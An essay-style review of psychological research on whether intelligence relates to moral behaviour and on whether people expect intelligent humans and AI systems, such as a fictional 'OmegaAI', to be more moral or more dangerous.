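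Neither trait has much to do with morality. Open people are curious and imaginative, and neurotic people worry a lot. The trait closest to kindness is agreeableness, and its correlation with intelligence in the 2022 analysis was weaker than −0.09. A larger analysis, *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability* (2023), found that some narrower parts of neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness are related to particular abilities. Individual studies can differ from the general pattern. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* (Colom and Shih Ma, 2024) found a correlation of −0.24 between agreeableness and ability, but its sample was just 299 Spanish students, most of them women.

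A newer questionnaire called HEXACO adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed. People who score low on it tend to score high on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* describes low honesty-humility as the core the three share. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (2013), Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues found no consistent link between these dark traits and intelligence in either direction, so honesty-humility is unlikely to be strongly related to intelligence.

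Psychopathy on its own is only very weakly linked to lower intelligence. In *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019), Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.07. If we picked two people at random, the more intelligent one would be the less psychopathic about 52 per cent of the time. More intelligent people scored slightly lower on the emotional part of psychopathy, which includes callousness and lack of guilt, but slightly higher on the interpersonal part, which includes superficial charm and manipulation. This gives a little support to the worry that intelligent people are smooth talkers, but not to the idea that they are heartless.

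Most of this research relies on what people say about themselves. Dishonest people may say they never cheat, and intelligent people may be better at spotting which answers look good. That second bias would make intelligent people seem better behaved than they are, so it can't be hiding a tendency for them to behave better.

### Moral reasoning

Intelligence is more clearly linked to how people reason about moral problems. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that this reasoning develops in stages. In his account, young children judge an act by whether it leads to punishment, older ones by whether other people or the law would approve of it, and a few adults by general principles. James Rest's Defining Issues Test, a common test of moral reasoning, asks people which considerations matter most in problems such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife.

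People who score well on the Defining Issues Test also tend to score well on tests of cognitive ability. In *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?* (1995), Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow argued that the test largely measures verbal ability. Someone with a large vocabulary can recognise a high-minded answer more easily, so a good score may reflect skill with abstract language more than moral insight.

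In *Intelligence and Moral Development*, Fair and Fasko (2025) review more than eighty years of research and find mixed results and weak methods. Researchers often compared "gifted" children with others without explaining what the gifted children were gifted at. One Spanish study of 44 children relied on an unspecified professional's opinion of who was highly able. Age can also matter more than intelligence. In a 1956 study by Shumsky, older children of average intelligence did better than younger, highly intelligent ones on two of four parts of moral judgement.

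In 2016 Beißert and Hasselhorn told 129 German children, aged six to eight, stories about a child who did something wrong, such as stealing another child's sweets. They asked how the wrongdoer would feel and why. The children's intelligence was unrelated to their answers. The children may have been too young for any difference to show, or the stories too easy. Intelligence might matter more for harder moral questions, such as how a hospital should share out organs.

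A recent British study found that more intelligent people care less about moral values. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates published it in the journal *Intelligence* as *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*. According to Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, 802 people filled in a questionnaire about six "foundations" of morality: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. About two weeks later, 463 of them took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. People with higher scores rated all six foundations as less important. A second study, of 857 new people, produced almost the same result.

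Zakharin and Bates think that analytical thinking may weaken people's gut reactions. If so, we should expect both good and bad effects. Someone less disgusted by an unfamiliar religion may treat their neighbours better, but someone less moved by suffering may treat them worse.

The links were modest, and they could partly reflect how people answer questionnaires. Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, and if people with lower intelligence scores do this more, they will seem to care more about everything. The result also fits badly with some earlier work. Reynolds, Makhanova and colleagues, in *Bound together for God and country*, found that less analytical thinkers put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, but not on the other values they measured. PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* reports a weak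 link between ability and valuing benevolence. Questionnaires about values also don't measure behaviour, and someone who gives care a middling score may still look after a sick friend.

Intelligent people don't seem to favour a particular moral theory. *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies in which intelligence was unrelated to whether people faced with a dilemma chose to sacrifice one person to save several.

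### Ethics professors

If thinking hard about morality makes people better, ethics professors should behave especially well. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel first checked this with library records. In *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), he reported that obscure ethics books, the kind borrowed mostly by professors and advanced students, were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

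For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed several hundred American professors about behavior such as voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with their mothers and answering students' emails. They checked some of the answers against the professors' actual behavior. Ethicists behaved no better overall than other philosophers or professors in other subjects.

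Opinion and conduct differed most on eating meat. About 60 per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not very different from 45 per cent of the other professors. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. They also found that ethicists generally behaved no better, though these ethicists did report eating less meat.

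Nearly all professors are intelligent, so these surveys compare people with different training rather than different IQs. Their results count against the idea that skill in moral argument improves conduct. But people with troublesome impulses may be drawn to ethics, so ethicists might have behaved worse if they had studied something else. An ethicist who eats steak even though he thinks it's wrong isn't necessarily an amoralist, because he may feel guilty.

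### Whether able people make better excuses

Antony suggested that clever, selfish people can invent better excuses. Psychologists have tested a related idea, that able reasoners are better at defending the side they already favour. For *Everyday Reasoning and the Roots of Intelligence* (1991), David Perkins, Michael Farady and Barbara Bushey asked people to list arguments about social questions. People with higher IQs thought of more arguments for their own side but hardly any more for the other side.

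In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 Americans the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, and among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Patients did better without the cream, since 84 per cent of them improved, compared with 75 per cent of those who used it. The cream seems to work if we look only at the largest number, but people who were good with numbers were more likely to see that it didn't.

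Other participants saw the same figures presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Here, people who were good with numbers often got the answer right only when it suited their politics. They seem to have accepted the obvious answer if they liked it and done the sums only if they didn't. As a result, liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who were bad with them.

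Many writers have cited this as proof that intelligence makes people more biased, but later evidence is against that claim. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested it on a large, representative American sample and reported the result in *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample* (2023). Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak had already concluded, in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), that the tendency to favour one's own side has very little to do with intelligence.

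So clever people can probably think of more excuses, but they aren't generally more biased than other people, or much less biased. Intelligence therefore doesn't seem to help people much in seeing through their own excuses. The crooked accountant could presumably give more reasons why hiding the loss was harmless than a less intelligent one could. But these studies were about politics and social questions, and they don't show whether having more reasons would make her more likely to hide it.

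### Whether making people more intelligent would make them better

Schooling is the closest researchers can get to raising some people's intelligence and seeing whether they become kinder. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018) that each extra year of school raises IQ by one to five points. If intelligence reduces crime, longer schooling should reduce it too.

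*The Association Between Academic Achievement and Subsequent Youth Offending*, a meta-analysis, finds a weak link between doing well at school and committing fewer crimes, but this may be because boys who are already getting into trouble neglect their homework. Economists have therefore studied changes in the law that forced some children to stay at school longer than others. In *The Effect of Education on Crime* (2004), Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti estimated that an extra year of school in the United States reduced the chance of being in prison by 0.10 percentage points for white men and 0.37 for black men. Randi Hjalmarsson and colleagues found in 2015 that an extra year of school in Sweden reduced men's chance of a conviction by about 7 per cent.

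This is good evidence that schooling reduces crime, but schooling does more than raise IQ. It also leaves teenagers less time for crime, and qualifications help people get jobs that they would risk losing by breaking the law. Some people may commit fewer crimes for these reasons without becoming more honest.

Philosophers have argued about what would happen if drugs or genetic technology could make everyone cleverer. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned that this could be disastrous, because it is easier to do great harm than great good, and scientific progress lets ever smaller groups kill large numbers of people. They concluded that we urgently need ways to improve people's moral character, perhaps with drugs or genetic treatments that strengthen altruism and a sense of justice. Without such improvements, they argued, it might be better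 not to make people cleverer.

John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that much wrongdoing depends on false beliefs and prejudice, which are best remedied by education and better reasoning. A racist, for instance, has false beliefs about other people as well as unpleasant feelings toward them. Harris adds that a treatment that made it impossible to do wrong would take away the freedom that gives doing right its value. Persson and Savulescu answer that people often know what is right and don't do it, and that someone who becomes more altruistic is no less free than someone born that way.

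The evidence on ethics professors supports Persson and Savulescu's view that people can know what is right without doing it. The research on schooling gives Harris some support, since education seems to reduce ordinary crime. But Persson and Savulescu are worried about catastrophic harm. Suppose one person in 100,000 would release a deadly virus if they knew how. If only 1,000 people know how, there is about a 1 per cent chance that any of them would do it. If 10 million people know how, we should expect about 100 to do it. Even if greater intelligence halved the proportion, we should still expect about 50. Harris can reply that a more intelligent population would also produce vaccines faster, so the danger depends on whether defences improve as quickly as weapons.

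The same arithmetic is also a problem for Persson and Savulescu's own proposal. If people could refuse a treatment that made them more altruistic, those who wanted to release a virus would presumably be the most likely to refuse it. Persson and Savulescu recognized this and suggested that safe moral enhancements should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water.

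## Whether people expect the intelligent to be good

More intelligent people behave at most slightly better on average, but others may expect something quite different of them. Everyday sayings are a poor guide to these expectations, because people are more likely to remark on a clever person who behaves badly than on one who behaves well. Psychologists have therefore given people a few facts about a stranger, such as how intelligent he is, and asked what else they think he is like.

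### Halo and compensation

Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2007) that people judge one another mainly on warmth, which covers friendliness and good will, and on competence, which covers intelligence and skill. They argue that this is because a social animal that meets another has to judge at once whether the other means well, and then whether it can act on its intentions.

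In 1968 Rosenberg and colleagues found that people who seem intelligent usually also seem good, and vice versa. Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt (2009), in *You want to appear competent?*, connect this with the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920. Our general feeling about somebody affects how we judge each of their qualities. For example, a teacher who admires a pupil's essays may also believe his excuses.

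The same pattern appears when people judge those they know. Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016), in *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*, asked 507 people to rate six others, including a parent, somebody they liked and somebody they disliked, on traits such as honesty and intelligence. Within each category of person, ratings of morality and competence correlated at about 0.53 on average. At that strength, whichever of two people was rated more competent would also be rated more moral about 68 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for most of the links between intelligence scores and actual conduct is at most about 56 per cent. The comparison is rough, because competence covers more than intelligence, but people probably see a closer connection than there is.

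Comparing two people can reverse the pattern. In *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005) described pairs of people or groups, one very competent and the other very incompetent, without making clear how warm either was. Participants rated the competent one as colder. Psychologists call this compensation, and it is common in stereotypes. For example, the French and the Belgians agree that the French are more competent than warm and the Belgians more warm than competent.

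Compensation can also occur when people judge one person alone. In *An advantage of appearing mean or lazy*, Kervyn, Bergsieker and colleagues (2016) gave 80 students five words about a man. One was always "industrious", and the other four made him sound either warm or cold. The students rated the cold man's competence at 6.7 on a nine-point scale, and the warm man's at 6.1. In earlier research, a person described only as very smart, hard-working and competent seemed less warm than someone described in generally favourable terms. Employers may likewise see a candidate as less warm if a reference praises only their intelligence.

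A person can be cold without being immoral, as when a surgeon is curt with patients but scrupulously honest. Landy and colleagues found that people judge morality separately from sociability, and that their ratings of morality were closer to their ratings of competence than to those of sociability. So people might expect the cleverer of two colleagues to be worse company but no less honest. This can't entirely explain away compensation, however, because the "warmth" ratings in the compensation experiments included words such as "caring" and "selfish", which describe morals as well as manners.

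### Whether wrongdoers seem less able

Hippias thought that liars were intelligent. Most people today seem to judge wrongdoers differently, although they don't realise it. Stellar and Willer (2018), in *Unethical and Inept?*, first asked 98 people whether somebody's private morals are relevant to how well they do their job. Eighty per cent said that private immorality is irrelevant to job performance, and 96 per cent said that a doctor's infidelity is irrelevant to his competence as a doctor.

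The researchers then described several people to 490 students and asked how good each was at his job, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some had stolen from a shop, neglected an elderly parent or cheated on a spouse. Others had failed to learn a skill, such as swimming. The students gave the wrongdoers 4.6 on average and the failed learners 6.3. The wrongdoers may have scored lower partly because the students disliked them more. But in another experiment, participants thought a man who had cheated in a laboratory task was less competent, even after the researchers allowed for how much the participants liked him.

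Stellar and Willer think people see wrongdoing as a sign of poor social intelligence, meaning that the wrongdoer doesn't understand others or know how to deal with them. In their last experiment, participants rated an immoral man 0.9 points less competent than a moral one on a ten-point scale. When participants also learned that both men were very good with people, the gap was only 0.3 points and no longer statistically significant. But the drop in the gap could easily be due to chance, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. If the explanation is right, only charming wrongdoers will still seem competent.

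### When ability counts against someone

Plato and Kant thought that ability makes a bad person more dangerous. To find out whether other people agree, Landy and colleagues gave 99 students pairs of words such as "dishonest" and "intelligent" and asked for their impression of a person with both traits. Competence improved the students' impressions of immoral people, but less than it improved their impressions of moral people. But when the researchers asked 113 other students what they would prefer an immoral person to be like, the students chose incompetence.

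These results are compatible. Someone can want a burglar to be clumsy without thinking better of him for it. Landy and colleagues explain that people have this preference because a competent person is more likely to get what he wants, whether it is good or bad. They also considered whether people simply think that immoral people don't deserve to be talented.

To rule this out, they described a man called Mike to 225 people and asked how their impression of him would change on learning that he was competent. Competence improved their impression when Mike was good or only slightly bad. When he was very bad, it made their impression slightly worse, but this could have been chance, and a further study found no clear difference. Learning that a very bad Mike was incompetent also made people think worse of him.

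People therefore seldom think worse of someone for being capable, though they may wish that a person they distrust were less capable. This fits the settlers in Northern Rhodesia, who minded Iain Macleod's cleverness because they believed he was using it against them.

### Tom and OmegaAI

Myers and Everett directly tested whether people infer goodness from intelligence. They ran nine studies with 3,895 participants and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. In one study, 695 people in the UK each read about a man called Tom or an AI system called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had found Tom or OmegaAI to be extremely high or very low in intelligence, and others read the same about morality.

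Participants expected an intelligent Tom to be more moral than an unintelligent one, and expected the same of OmegaAI. Intelligence accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in morality ratings, excluding variation due to the other factors in the analysis (partial eta squared = 0.11). Participants also inferred intelligence from morality, with a slightly larger effect (0.15), and thought an immoral Tom was especially unintelligent.

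The study compared extremely high intelligence with very low intelligence, so it doesn't show that people think brilliant men are morally better than average ones. Participants may mainly have doubted whether a man with very low intelligence could tell right from wrong. If so, they may believe only that virtue requires some intelligence, as Aristotle did, and not that more intelligence always makes people more virtuous.

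Participants might also have been thinking of moral competence rather than moral motivation, so Myers and Everett asked 353 people about the two separately. They told them to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to Bostrom's definition. Three questions measured moral competence: how much Tom knows about moral norms, whether he can predict when his actions will turn out well or badly, and whether he can explain why they were right or wrong. Another three measured moral motivation: how much he wants to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

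Intelligence had a very large effect on expected moral competence (0.50) and a smaller one on expected moral motivation (0.16). The first expectation is reasonable, since someone who is good at achieving his goals will probably be good at predicting how his actions will affect other people. The second is harder to justify, as the crooked accountant shows. Participants may have been thinking partly of ability here too, because the question about fairness mentioned being "unbiased and impartial", which can take careful thought as well as good will.

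In the last study, the researchers asked 365 people directly how a sudden rise in intelligence would change Tom or OmegaAI. Participants expected moral competence to rise most, but moral motivation to rise too. They openly endorsed a connection, whereas Stellar and Willer's participants denied one that affected their own judgements.

The same study suggests that people trust good motives more than moral understanding. Those who expected a larger rise in moral motivation also expected a larger rise in trustworthiness. Among people who expected the same rise in motivation, those who expected a larger rise in moral competence expected slightly less trustworthiness. The second result was only just statistically significant, but it makes sense, because someone who understands exactly what is right but cares no more about it than before may be better at finding ways to avoid doing it.

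A halo effect might explain much of this, since "extremely high in intelligence" is a compliment. Myers and Everett doubt that it explains everything, because intelligence affected some ratings much more than others. Their argument isn't conclusive, because a halo effect could be stronger for qualities that resemble intelligence, as moral competence does.

In several studies, people inferred morality from intelligence more strongly for an AI, OmegaAI, than for a man, Tom. When a breakthrough made each of them far more intelligent, Tom's morality rating rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale and OmegaAI's by about 1.1. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable AI systems tend to match human moral judgements better, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. People who credit the intelligence itself may therefore be roughly right about current systems for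 the wrong reason, and would misjudge a capable system that nobody had trained to behave well.

### Sudden intelligence and danger

People can expect someone to be more moral and still think he is more dangerous. In two of the studies, Tom began with very low intelligence and then took a newly invented pill that made him intelligent "at a super-human level". Participants thought the pill would make him more moral, but also more dangerous, and they didn't trust him any more than before. Myers and Everett's five main studies gave mixed results about danger:

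| How intelligence differed | Danger from Tom | Danger from OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Very high or very low | Lower when high | No clear difference |
| Suddenly raised | Higher | Not lower |
| Very high or very low, defined as achieving goals | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Suddenly raised, defined as achieving goals | Higher | Slightly lower |
| Suddenly raised, with direct questions about the change | Higher | Higher |

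Tom seemed slightly more dangerous in all three studies in which he became highly intelligent overnight, but never when he had always been highly intelligent. Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence has two opposite effects on how dangerous someone seems, because people expect the intelligent to have better motives but also a greater capacity for harm. This could explain why the results vary, but not why the capacity for harm should matter more when the intelligence is new.

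The pill was artificial, worked quickly and took Tom beyond any normal human level. Research on brain implants helps to separate these factors. *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments on implants that improve memory, general intelligence or emotional stability. People generally approved of using them to treat an illness, and even to reach the best level that humans can naturally achieve, but were more opposed to going beyond it. All the implants were artificial, so artificiality alone can't explain the difference.

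According to Myers and Everett, the implant research also linked superhuman ability with perceived immorality, whereas their own participants thought the pill made Tom slightly more moral. They suggest brain implants may seem impure or unnatural. The two sets of studies may also have measured different things. A person could think Tom was wrong to take the pill and still expect him to understand other people better afterwards.

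People may also object to drugs that improve thinking because they consider them unfair. Faber, Savulescu and Douglas (2016) tested this in *Why is Cognitive Enhancement Deemed Unacceptable?*, along with whether people object because they think the users' achievements are hollow or undeserved. A student could resent a classmate for passing an exam on such a drug without being afraid of him.

### What people may mean by "too clever"

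These findings suggest that people can call someone "too clever by half" without believing that intelligence and goodness conflict. They may expect intelligent people to be morally better in general and still be wary of particular kinds of cleverness. For example, a woman might assume that her daughter's bright fiancé is decent, but become uneasy when he talks his way out of a third speeding fine.

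The experiments support some versions of this idea better than others. There is good evidence that people would rather a bad person were less able, and that they often think the more able of two people is colder. There is some evidence that they are wary of intelligence that is acquired suddenly or exceeds human limits. But there is little sign that they fear unusual intelligence in itself, since participants thought Tom was less dangerous when experts rated him extremely high on every test than when experts rated him very low. A man made superhuman by a pill is also very different from a politician who plays bridge well, such as Macleod, who had been clever for years when Lord Salisbury complained about him.

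None of the main experiments tested the word "clever", which, unlike "intelligent", can suggest slyness. People might have rated Tom as less moral if Myers and Everett had told them that experts found him "extremely clever".

Their participants were also nearly all British and took part online, so the results may not hold elsewhere. In one Kenyan village, people rating children they knew treated cleverness and consideration for others as separate qualities. The other experiments relied mostly on American and French-speaking students and on paid online volunteers.

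Tom is fictional, and participants knew almost nothing about him except how intelligent he was. Anyone who has to guess a stranger's morals from one fact will use that fact, even if they would ignore it after working with him for a month. Most of the ratings also came from single questions, such as "How moral do you think Tom is?", which people can interpret in different ways. If participants had to lend money to real partners whose test scores they could see, their choices would show whether they act on these expectations when a mistake would cost them money.
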